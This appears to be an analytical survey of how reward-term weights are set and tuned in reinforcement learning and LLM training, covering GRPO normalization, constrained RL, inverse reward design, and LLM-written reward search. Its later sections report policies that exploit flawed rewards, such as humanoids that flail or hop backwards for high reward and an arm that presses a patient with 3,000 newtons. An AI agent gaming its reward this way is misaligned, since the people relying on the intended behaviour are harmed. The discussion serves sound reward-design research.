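Pan and colleagues kept the coefficients fixed and varied the agent. For each of their misweighted rewards, they trained neural networks whose parameter counts differed by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. Their summary lists three of the four misweightings as harmless: penalizing acceleration too lightly in traffic, penalizing harm to health too lightly in an epidemic, and giving smooth movement too little weight in an Atari game. The fourth penalized lane changes too lightly, and the true reward dropped sharply once the network was large enough.

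A coefficient can pass every test with a small agent and fail with a larger one. When the true reward drops suddenly with a larger agent, Pan and colleagues call it a phase transition. They found phase transitions under four of their nine rewards, but only one of those four had badly weighted terms. The other three had terms that were wrong, missing or measured too narrowly.

The summary may understate the harm from wrong weights, since longer training on the Atari reward lowered the true score. The paper later uses both misweighted traffic rewards to test ways of detecting bad policies. For that test, one of the researchers labelled 7 of 10 policies problematic under one reward and 9 of 12 under the other, although the summary lists one of these rewards as harmless. The labels compare each policy's true reward with that of other policies, which may explain why they disagree with the summary.

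These results support Knox and colleagues' suspicion that a reward function tuned on briefly trained agents may fail when the final agent trains for longer. The results don't show how wrong a coefficient can be before it does harm, because Pan and colleagues tried only one wrong setting for each misweighted reward.

### Ranking 5,196 reward functions

The most striking evidence of sensitivity comes from the grid task where an agent must drink before it can eat. Booth and colleagues gave each of the four situations one of nine values between −1 and 1. They removed some combinations that obviously favoured drinking for ever, which left 5,196 reward functions, and trained ten agents on each. They ranked these functions by how many steps the agents had spent fed, then changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked them again.

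Kendall's correlation compares two such rankings. It is 1 if they agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. If there are no ties, a correlation of τ means that a share of (1 + τ)/2 of all pairs are in the same order in both rankings:

| Settings compared | Kendall correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factors 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 | 53.5% |
| Discount factors 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 | 52% |
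| Discount factors 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 | 55.5% |

Someone who knew which of two reward functions worked better at a discount factor of 0.99 could predict which worked better at 0.8 barely more often than by chance.

Booth and colleagues counted fed steps throughout training, so their scores depend on both how good the policy was and how quickly the agent learned it. A change in the scores therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the best policy changed. One of their reward functions gives 0.1 points for being fed and not thirsty and −1 for everything else. Agents trained on it were fed for about 47 steps per episode at a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 6 at 0.99. Eating as often as possible is the best policy at both discount factors, because nothing else earns more than −1, so the difference almost certainly comes from how the agents learned.

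The choice of algorithm mattered too. Booth and colleagues trained four algorithms on 107 reward functions that practitioners had written. Five of the six pairwise correlations between algorithms were between −0.08 and 0.13, and the sixth was 0.25. The low correlations are less surprising because all 107 reward functions had passed the validity test in the easier layouts, which removed the worst ones. One reward function kept agents fed for about 46 steps per episode with one algorithm and almost none with another. The researchers had singled it out for this extreme gap. When they repeated the comparison 30 times, the averages were about 28 and 3 steps.

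The results of the arm study and the grid study conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies measured different things. The arm's bonus coefficient changed how fast agents learned, but not their final success rate. Agents needed about 12 million steps at a coefficient of 8, 17 million at 50 and 24 million at 100, and all of them trained for 35 million, which was enough. If the researchers had counted successes during training, as Booth and colleagues counted fed steps, the button task would have looked more sensitive to the coefficient. The tasks also differ in that an agent in the grid can easily earn a steady reward by staying at the water, while an arm that does nothing keeps losing points for distance.

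### Terms that vary within a group of answers

Developers of language models also combine several rewards, such as one for a correct answer and one for a short answer. A common training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write a group of answers to each question. It adds up the weighted terms for each answer, then normalizes the totals within the group:

advantage = (total for this answer − group mean) / group standard deviation

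Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. With two reward terms, the top of the fraction is

w₁ × (f₁ − group mean of f₁) + w₂ × (f₂ − group mean of f₂)

A term's influence depends on its coefficient times its spread across the answers in a group. A term that has the same value for every answer has no influence, however large its coefficient.

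Suppose correctness has a coefficient of 10 and brevity a coefficient of 0.1. If all the answers to a hard question are wrong, their rewards differ only in brevity. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels brevity's coefficient, and the push towards short answers is as strong as it would be with a coefficient of 10. On a question with both right and wrong answers, correctness dominates. The effects of the coefficients therefore vary between questions, and they change during training as the model's answers become more alike. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper about turning music into computer programs, warns that terms with high variance can dominate even when the weights are meant to let several terms count.

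A penalty for invalid answers gives a less obvious example. Take four answers, of which three are valid and earn 0.82, 0.80 and 0.78 for quality. The fourth is invalid and receives a fixed penalty:

| Answer | Advantage with a penalty of −1 | Advantage with a penalty of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Valid, 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Valid, 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Invalid | −1.73 | −1.73 |

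When the penalty changes from −1 to 0, the invalid answer still scores far below the others, and its advantage after normalization stays the same. A reader would expect this change to remove the penalty, but its main effect is to widen the gap between the best and worst valid answers from about 0.05 to 0.12. So the penalty's size mainly affects how much quality counts among the valid answers.

### Weights that did not steer

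In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) tested whether reward weights can steer a language model towards a chosen quality. They trained Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (14 billion) to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. The reward combined three scores between 0 and 1 for how well a diagram followed the notation's rules, how easy it was to read, and how closely it matched a reference diagram. They normalized the total rewards within groups of four answers.

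They compared equal weights with weights of 60% for one quality and 20% for each of the others. In this table, each cell gives the average score for the emphasized quality, first with equal weights and then with the extra emphasis:

| Emphasized quality | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Following the rules | 0.926 → 0.662 | 0.888 → 0.881 |
| Easy to read | 0.934 → 0.813 | 0.923 → 0.946 |
| Matching the reference | 0.594 → 0.564 | 0.567 → 0.548 |

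Only one of the six changes went in the intended direction. Llama also produced valid diagrams for only 38 of the 105 test descriptions when the reward emphasized the match with the reference, compared with 102 under equal weights.

Rombach and colleagues suggest that the four answers in a group may have differed too little in the emphasized quality to give a useful signal. This is consistent with how group normalization works, but they did not report how much the answers varied within groups. They also suggest that the three qualities depend on the same structure, so optimizing one disrupts the others.

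The rewards as written don't give the worse diagrams higher scores. The Llama model trained on the reward that emphasizes rules averages about 0.32 under that reward on the test descriptions, counting each invalid diagram as −1. The Llama model trained with equal weights averages 0.81 under the same reward. In five of the six cases, the model trained with equal weights scores higher on the weighted reward than the model trained on that reward. Someone who predicted the best policy from the weights might well have been right, but training did not find that policy.

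Chance may also account for much of the difference. Rombach and colleagues included two mathematically identical versions of the equal-weights reward, implemented with different code. Llama scored 0.926 for following the rules with one version and 0.869 with the other. When training started from a Llama model that had not first practised on example diagrams, the two scores were 0.664 and 0.839. The lower score is almost the same as the 0.662 that they attribute to emphasizing rules. Their significance tests compare scores across the test descriptions, not across repeated training runs, so the tests can't rule out an unlucky run. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a threefold weight doesn't reliably steer the model, but weak evidence that unequal weights do harm.

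Changing the penalty for invalid diagrams from −1 to 0 made no significant difference to Llama but had a large effect on Qwen. The readability score of Qwen's diagrams rose from 0.923 to 0.964, but their score for following the rules fell from 0.888 to 0.750 and hardly varied between descriptions. Qwen was using one simple template for every description. Rombach and colleagues think the penalty had kept the diagrams varied, because different descriptions need different structures to be valid. The calculation in the table of advantages suggests that removing the penalty may instead have given differences in quality more weight and pushed Qwen harder towards the easiest gain. Nobody has tested either explanation.

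They blame the template on the design of the reward. But under the reward without the penalty, the Qwen model trained with the penalty would average about 0.76, slightly more than the 0.75 that the template earns. The template is therefore probably not the best policy under that reward, and training again seems partly responsible for the failure.

### Normalizing each term separately

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, proposes a change to how GRPO normalizes rewards. GRPO adds the terms and then normalizes the total. The new method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, normalizes each term within the group first, then multiplies the results by the coefficients and adds them up. Finally, it normalizes the sums across the whole batch of questions.

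Suppose the model writes two answers, each of which can earn one point for correctness and one for format. If one answer earns nothing, GRPO gives the pair advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the other earns one point or two. Normalizing each reward separately gives −1.41 and 1.41, before the batch step, when the other answer earns both points, so an answer that is better in both ways gets a larger advantage than one that is better in only one.

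Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on using software tools, solving mathematics problems and writing code, and report better results with theirs on all three. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, their method's accuracy was up to 6.3% higher than GRPO's with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and up to 2.3% higher with a 4-billion-parameter model, and more of the answers stayed short. With GRPO, the correctness reward in the mathematics task began to decline after about 400 training steps. When the researchers removed the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, the model trained on the tool task matched their method's gains in correctness but did not learn the required format. All these results come from the method's inventors, and both mathematics models are small by current standards.

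Separate normalization brings coefficients closer to how people read them. In any group where two terms both vary, the one with a coefficient of 2 has twice the weight of the one with a coefficient of 1, whatever their units. But the method discards the size of the differences. If the model writes two answers and the brevity term counts words, a difference between 500 and 501 words has as much influence as a difference between 500 and 5,000. The right weight then depends on the range of the term's values, as it does for rescaled attributes in decision analysis, but here the range changes with every question.

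Liu and colleagues found that, even with separate normalization, the model often concentrated on one objective regardless of the weights when that objective was much easier than the others. Very unequal weights could help, but not reliably. It worked better to give the model the easier reward only when its score on the harder one reached a threshold. For example, an answer might get credit for being short only if it is also correct. Under this rule, the model's behaviour reflected changes to the weights more faithfully.

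## Alternatives to setting weights by hand

Giving credit for a short answer only when it is correct replaces a choice of weights with a rule. Other methods adjust the coefficients during training, let people choose among trained behaviours, or infer the weights from what people write or prefer. Language models can also search for weights by trial and error. Roy surveys strategies for specifying rewards and concludes that none suits every application. All the methods below still depend on a human judgement, such as a limit or a preference, which people can also get wrong.

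### Stating a limit instead of a penalty

In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer gives the agent one objective to maximize and sets limits on unwanted quantities, such as crashing on at most 1% of jobs. A common training method gives each limit its own penalty coefficient, called a Lagrange multiplier and written λ, and adjusts it as the agent learns. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* explains the rule. If C is the expected total of the unwanted quantity under the current policy and d is the limit, then after each round of training

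λ_new = max(0, λ_old + η × (C − d))

where η controls the size of the adjustment. The penalty rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below. It never becomes negative, which would reward crashes.

Suppose the delivery robot has a step cost of 0.05, a crash limit of 1% and η = 100, and that training finds the best policy in every round. With no penalty, the robot drives fast and crashes on 5% of jobs, so the penalty rises by 100 × 0.04 = 4 points a round. After 18 rounds it reaches 72, just above the break-even value of 71.6, and the robot switches to careful driving. It now crashes on only 0.1% of jobs, so the penalty falls by 0.9 points a round until the robot switches back. From then on, the robot drives fast in about 18% of rounds, its crash rate averages 1%, and the penalty stays near the shadow price without anyone having calculated it. But the final policy is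 either fast or careful, so it crashes on either 5% or 0.1% of jobs rather than 1%.

An adjustable penalty also adapts to a new environment, but the designer has to word the limit as carefully as they would choose a fixed penalty. In the town where the careful route takes 200 steps, a fixed penalty of 100 made the robot drive fast on every job. With a limit of 1%, the penalty would rise to about 150, and the robot would meet the limit by driving fast on a fifth of its jobs and declining the rest, which the designer may not have wanted. Limiting crashes per delivery would prevent this, because declining a job does not lower that rate. With at most one crash per 100 deliveries, the robot's best policy is to drive fast on about 18% of jobs and carefully on the rest.

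The same paper shows how hard it can be to find fixed penalties by searching. In its navigation task, the researchers tried seven penalties for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained an agent with every combination:

| Requirements | Training runs | Runs that met the requirements and did the main task well |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the marker | 7 | several |
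| Also avoid forbidden terrain | 49 | 2 |
| Also avoid running out of energy | 343 | 0 |

The last row doesn't prove that no penalties would work, because seven values make a coarse grid and each agent trained for only 3 million steps. But few designers would try 343 combinations by hand.

### Limits that the agent can meet

A designer may not know which limits the robot can meet. Suppose the delivery robot cannot decline jobs, so it crashes on at least 0.1% of them whatever it does. With a limit of 0.05%, the penalty would keep rising throughout training, until deliveries hardly counted. A limit of 10% would have no effect, because the robot would meet it even when driving fast.

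Choosing a limit is even harder when the unwanted quantity has no familiar unit. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* mentions researchers who first had to train an agent without limits to learn what values were typical. The paper instead counts only yes-or-no events, so each limit is a share of time steps. A reviewer can understand "look at the marker 90% of the time" without knowing any other number in the reward function, but can't tell whether the agent can do that while also meeting its other limits.

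Having several limits at once can also interfere with training. If the agent takes a long time to discover a required behaviour, the multiplier for that requirement can grow so large that learning becomes unstable. The researchers therefore rescale the multipliers so that they and the weight on the main task add up to 1. This leaves little weight for the main task while the agent does not yet meet its limits. To address this, they make success at the main task another requirement, so someone also has to decide how much success is enough.

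Unlike a weight, a limit of 1% gives the delivery robot no reason to crash less often once it meets the limit. A limit therefore suits a motor that overheats above a known temperature better than it suits crashes. People can also misjudge the limit. One crash per 100 trips may look strict, but on trips of 1 km it is 20 times the crash rate that Knox and colleagues estimated for a drunk teenage driver.

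### Constraints for legged robots

Kim, Oh and colleagues tried this approach on walking robots in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023). They write that controllers for such robots often need ten or more reward terms, and that tuning the coefficients often takes several months. Hwangbo, a member of the team, had earlier estimated about two days for one walking robot, so the effort evidently varies widely. Their method keeps three reward terms and turns the other requirements into more than ten constraints. The team used it to train controllers for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot, and had to modify only one reward coefficient.

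Kim and colleagues avoided the multiplier rule because it is sensitive to its settings and often makes training unstable. They built on a method that uses a logarithmic barrier. In its basic form, with one limit, the agent maximizes

J + (1/t) × log(d − C)

where J is the expected return and t is a constant. As C approaches the limit d, the logarithm falls towards minus infinity. One more unit of C reduces the total by about 1/(t(d − C)), so the barrier acts like a penalty coefficient that grows as the agent nears the limit.

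With a 1% limit and t = 10, the delivery robot's best policy is to drive fast on 15.5% of jobs, which gives a crash rate of about 0.86%. At that rate, the barrier's effective penalty is 71.6 points per crash, the same as the shadow price. Because the barrier is curved, a mixture of fast and careful driving can score higher than either alone, which is impossible with a fixed penalty.

The logarithm is undefined once the robot exceeds a limit, as an untrained robot usually does. Kim and colleagues therefore set each limit according to how well the current policy performs, and use the barrier to guide the robot towards the real limit.

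This method leaves designers with nearly as many numbers to choose, since more than ten limits replace a similar number of coefficients. But many of the limits are easier to choose and check. For example, the hardware determines a joint's maximum angle, and software can read it from the robot's description file. Other constraints reflect the designers' preferences. One requires a trotting gait. Kim and colleagues point out that this constraint can apply to four-legged robots of any size, but it also rules out other gaits that might have worked better.

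Newer work extends constraints to cases where a simulator is not enough. The multiplier rule raises a penalty only after the robot exceeds a limit, which may be too late if it is learning in the real world. In *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), the ratio of the main reward to the penalties shrinks as the robot approaches a limit and grows again when the robot is safely inside it. The paper reports that a physical four-legged robot learned to walk from scratch within an hour without falling, though someone still had to choose the limits. *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) allows different limits in training and in use, so an operator can adjust them after training, whereas changing a reward coefficient usually means retraining.

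Constraints can also replace weights that took a long search to find. The designers of an earlier reward function for human-like walking chose its four weights through an extensive search for the closest match to human gait. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from that reward function and restates the problem with constraints.

### Choosing among trained behaviours

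Designers can also postpone the choice of weights until they have behaviour to look at. They train policies with many different weightings and let people choose among the results. At a step cost of 0.05, crash penalties of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 would give the delivery robot's owner three distinct options:

| Policy | Deliveries per 1,000 jobs | Steps per job | Crashes per 1,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
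| Fast | 950 | 40 | 50 |
| Careful | 999 | 120 | 1 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The owner can choose from this table without interpreting any coefficients.

The main drawback is the amount of training. Covering three penalties in the navigation task took 343 runs and about a billion time steps. Testing seven values for each of the seven ratios between the lunar lander's eight coefficients would take 823,543 runs. Designers can avoid much of this training by focusing on the weights at which the best policy changes, or by training a single model that takes the desired trade-off as an input. Roy's thesis includes an example from drug discovery, in which a model generates molecules to match a chosen combination of properties.

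People also need the right information about each policy. Someone who watches ten clips of fast driving has a 60% chance of seeing no crash, so people need counts of rare events over many runs. The table can't include anything that nobody measures, such as how much the robot annoys pedestrians. The table may also leave out a good compromise, because some policies are not optimal under any weights.

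### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the idea that designers choose weights with particular environments in mind. In the paper's example, a robot has to reach a target and should prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer tests the reward function on maps of dirt and grass, but the robot later encounters lava. Because the designer never considered lava, the reward function gives no reason to avoid it, and the robot may drive through it while maximizing reward.

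Their method treats the written weights as evidence about the true ones. It assumes that designers tend to write weights that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind:

P(written weights | true weights) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is the expected true return of the behaviour that the written weights produce in that environment. The constant β represents the designer's skill, and a higher value makes poor choices less likely. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible set of true weights. The test maps contained no lava, so any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour there, and all those weights remain plausible. The robot plans for the worst of the plausible weights, so it goes round the lava.

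In small simulated worlds, a robot using this method reliably avoided lava when it could recognise lava as a separate kind of terrain. The method also helped when the robot received only 50 raw measurements for each square of the map. Avoiding lava was much harder when the software first classified every square as dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes classified lava as the target.

The delivery robot shows both the benefit and the drawback of this caution. Suppose the designer tests a crash penalty of 100 in the old town and sees careful driving. Any penalty from 72 to 3,990 would have produced the same driving there, so the method treats them all as about equally plausible. In the new town, where the careful route takes 200 steps, a penalty of 100 leads to fast driving. A robot that plans for a penalty of 3,990 instead declines every job, so it avoids crashes but makes no deliveries.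 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. They expect robots will need to ask the designer further questions.

The method assumes that designers choose weights that work at least in the environments they considered. That assumption is doubtful, because many reward functions in the Hungry Thirsty study failed in layouts that the participants knew about, largely for the same reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave modeling such systematic errors and running tests on human designers for future work.

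### Designing for one environment at a time

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) uses the same kind of inference to make the designer's task easier. When someone tunes one reward function for several environments, a change that fixes the behaviour in one often spoils it in another. In this method, the designer writes a separate reward function for each environment. The software uses all of these functions to infer a probability distribution over the true weights, and the robot plans with the average of that distribution.

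Two studies tested this with people recruited online. In the first, 30 participants used sliders to set the weights for finding routes across five grid maps. In the second, 60 participants set four weights for a simulated robot arm moving near a person, a vase and a table. Across both studies, participants found it easier to design a reward function for each environment separately than to design one for all the environments, and it took them 51.4% less time on average. In environments they had not seen, designing separately also led to 69.8% less *regret*, the amount of true reward lost by not following the best possible path.

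To test whether the inference alone produced these gains, the researchers also applied it to the reward functions that participants had designed for all the environments at once. Designing a reward function for each environment separately still gave lower regret.

In further studies on grid maps, the method did better when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types. It made little difference when each map had only two, probably because the trade-offs were then easy to find either way. It also made little difference when each map had all five, because every map was then as complicated as the whole problem. Regret was lower with the method whether there were three, five, seven or nine maps, but the saving in time was significant only with five.

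Ratner and colleagues showed participants the path the robot should take, so the study tests whether people can find weights that produce a known behaviour, not whether they know what behaviour they want. Participants could also see the new path whenever they changed the weights. In reinforcement learning, seeing the effect of a change requires a training run, so needing fewer attempts would save far more time, but people might also learn less from each attempt.

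### Finding the environment that exposes a bad weighting

Someone who designs for one environment at a time still has to decide which environments to use. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, have software suggest them. The software keeps a set of plausible weights, as in inverse reward design, and looks for the environment where the designer's next reward function would reveal the most:

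information gain = present uncertainty about the weights − expected uncertainty after the designer's next choice

For the delivery robot, this favours towns where plausible penalties lead to different behaviour. Another town where every penalty from 72 to 3,990 produces careful driving would be useless. The town with the 200-step route is more informative. The robot should drive fast there if the right penalty is below 150 and decline if it is above, so the designer has to decide which behaviour is right.

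He and Dragan tested the method on a reward function with six weights, for a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane among other cars and obstacles. In experiments with simulated designers, the suggested roads led to lower regret than random roads or the most crowded ones. Earlier versions of the reward function may already handle a crowded road well, even though it is hard to drive on. One of the useful suggestions was a road with only two other cars, where the current weights caused a crash.

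They then asked 14 robotics experts from their own university to design reward functions over four rounds. The suggested roads again worked best, leading to the fewest violations of seven criteria, such as not colliding and not leaving the road. The experts could also recognise failures that the criteria missed. In some of the situations they rated worst, the car narrowly avoided a collision but met all seven criteria. Comparing a crash with staying parked, as Knox and colleagues did, would not reveal these near misses either.

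The search requires a lot of computing because, for each suggestion, the software has to find the best path for every sampled set of weights in every candidate environment. With 500 samples and 100 environments, that would be 50,000 planning problems. This was feasible with a simplified car and a fast planner, but He and Dragan say that running ordinary reinforcement learning for each problem would be intractable. The method also can only suggest situations from its collection of environments, and the designer still has to work out how to change the weights after seeing a failure.

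### Fitting weights to preferences

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, published in August 2026, asks people to compare outcomes instead of setting weights. Knox, who led the audit of driving rewards, is one of its two authors. Each question offers two invented trajectories, described by their totals on every reward term. If x⁺ and x⁻ are the totals for the preferred and the rejected trajectory, the weights w must satisfy

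w · (x⁺ − x⁻) ≥ 0

This rules out all the weights on one side of a plane. The next question is chosen to make its plane pass near the centre of the remaining region, so the answer rules out a large share of it.

With only two terms, this is a binary search. Suppose a designer believes that avoiding one crash is worth between 0 and 100,000 extra steps. The designer first judges whether one crash is better or worse than 50,000 extra steps, and the software halves the range according to the answer. After 17 answers, the range is less than one step wide. With n terms, the number of questions needed for a given precision grows roughly in proportion to n log n.

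The questions concern amounts, as in swing weighting, so people don't have to say how important crashes are in general. But the paper contains no experiments, and real answers may be less reliable than the method requires. The questions are constructed so that no answer can contradict earlier ones, so the software can't detect a mistake. If the designer in the example wrongly prefers the crash to 50,000 extra steps, the method discards every higher value, and the remaining questions only narrow a range that excludes the right value. Repeating some questions would help reveal such mistakes but would make the interview longer.

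The terms can be wrong even if the weights match the answers perfectly. The framework's first step is to ask why each objective matters, so that avoiding traffic becomes saving time. The next is to find something measurable. For avoiding collisions, it suggests, for example, peak acceleration or jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. That measure would also register emergency braking that prevents a collision, and it might miss a gentle bump into a pedestrian.

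Fitted weights also don't guarantee that an agent will learn. Under the framework, designers leave out shaping terms at first, to keep the reward close to what people want, and can add them if the agent gets too little guidance. As with swing weighting, designers can't set the coefficients of those terms by asking about preferences.

### Language models that write and revise rewards

Language models can do the trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compares systems that do this. A language model reads a description of the task and writes several reward functions. The software trains a policy with each one and scores the policies. Usually it then keeps the best reward function and gives the results to the model, which writes a new set.

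The results can vary widely within a single round. In one example, a model wrote eight reward functions for a robot arm that had to press a button, and all eight passed the checks for errors before training. The best policy trained with these functions succeeded in 89% of attempts and the worst in none.

The researchers built a benchmark called BIRD and used it to compare six published systems on simulated robot tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the reward functions. Five of the systems trained 40 policies per search, eight in each of five rounds, and the sixth trained only four. REvolve, which keeps many reward functions and combines parts of them, did best except on humanoid robots, where RDA beat it. None of the other systems was consistently better than the rest.

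The researchers also tested 30 design choices separately, and only four clearly helped. One was to use the version of the policy that earned the most under its own reward during training, instead of the final version. They combined a few simple choices into two new systems, which ranked first and second across all 21 tasks. They had developed one of the systems on four of these tasks, but the ranking stayed the same without those four.

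Later rounds brought smaller gains. The researchers think this is because most of the reward functions are weighted sums, and later revisions mainly tune the coefficients instead of changing the structure. The systems therefore seem to do much the same as the driving teams who tuned their coefficients by hand, but with many more attempts. The extra attempts require a lot of computing. On the humanoid tasks, each search took about 24 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

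The searches improved the policies without making the reward functions more like the *reference rewards* supplied with the benchmarks. The researchers measured the difference with a distance that ignores potential-based shaping. Across 40 combinations of system and robot-arm task, the distance fell significantly between the first and last rounds in only one case and rose in 10. The distance also hardly predicted the trained policies' scores. The language models' reward functions were all much closer to the reference than random ones were, so this doesn't mean that any reward function would work. But a reviewer who compared them with a trusted formula would have learned little about which would produce the best policy.

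### High scores for unnatural movement

A search can only improve what its score measures. To see whether high scores reflected good behaviour, two of the researchers rated 257 video clips for whether the robot completed the task and whether it moved naturally. One of the four sets of tasks, HumanoidBench, includes walking and crawling with a simulated humanoid. Of the 67 learned HumanoidBench policies they rated, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, but the raters judged all nine unnatural, with some robots flailing wildly.

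The problem looks like a missing term, and different weights would probably not have prevented it. The reference reward multiplies posture, speed and low effort together, so a coefficient on any one of them would only rescale the whole product. None of these factors measures whether the robot moves like a person. The researchers also wrote two simple programs by hand, one that made the robot hop facing backwards and one that made it rock in place, and both earned about as much reward as the learned policies.

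Poorly chosen weights may also explain another failure. A robot arm meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the reference reward even though at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The reference rewards for this group of tasks include terms for contact force, so a larger coefficient on those terms might have helped, but the researchers did not test one.

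Both raters were authors of the paper. They knew the purpose of the study, but not which system had produced each clip. Their ratings agreed less on naturalness (rank correlation 0.54) than on completion (0.83). These limitations probably don't affect the humanoid result much, because 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings for humanoids were the lowest possible, and the raters were highly confident in all of them. The humanoid result doesn't describe every task, however. Of the 75 clips that showed a task as largely or fully complete, only 11 had very low naturalness ratings.

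Some systems, including RDA, replace the benchmark score with a model's ratings of video frames. On high-scoring policies, the model's ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for human raters. On weaker policies, the model did about as well as the human raters. Its ratings therefore become a worse guide as the policies improve. Having people check the videos only partly solves this, because some problems, such as excessive force, are hard to see.

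### Language models as reviewers before training

Every method that searches by training would use less compute if it could identify bad reward functions before training on them. Some of the systems in BIRD try to do this. CARD stores trajectories from earlier rounds and rejects a new reward function if it doesn't score the successful ones above the failed ones. Like the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, this check compares returns, so the software doesn't have to interpret the reward's coefficients.

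A check that requires each reward function to score an expert's behaviour above random behaviour can be too easy to pass. The BIRD researchers tried one while developing their systems, but removed it because it rejected none of about 600 candidates.

RF-Agent comes closer to using a language model as a reviewer. The model rates the design of each reward function, and the search uses these ratings to decide which ones to develop further. BIRD added a similar rating to one of its experimental systems. That version's success rate was 0.02 below RDA's, with a confidence interval from −0.16 to +0.11, so the result is inconclusive. It is also weak evidence of the model's skill as a reviewer, because BIRD did not report how well the ratings predicted training results.

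A direct test would be to show a language model two reward functions and ask which will train the better policy, as Muslimani and colleagues asked practitioners. The BIRD searches involved training policies with roughly 50,000 reward functions, so their results could supply the correct answers. The test should include pairs in which the larger coefficient belongs to the term with less influence on behaviour. Otherwise, a model that treats coefficients as measures of importance could score well.
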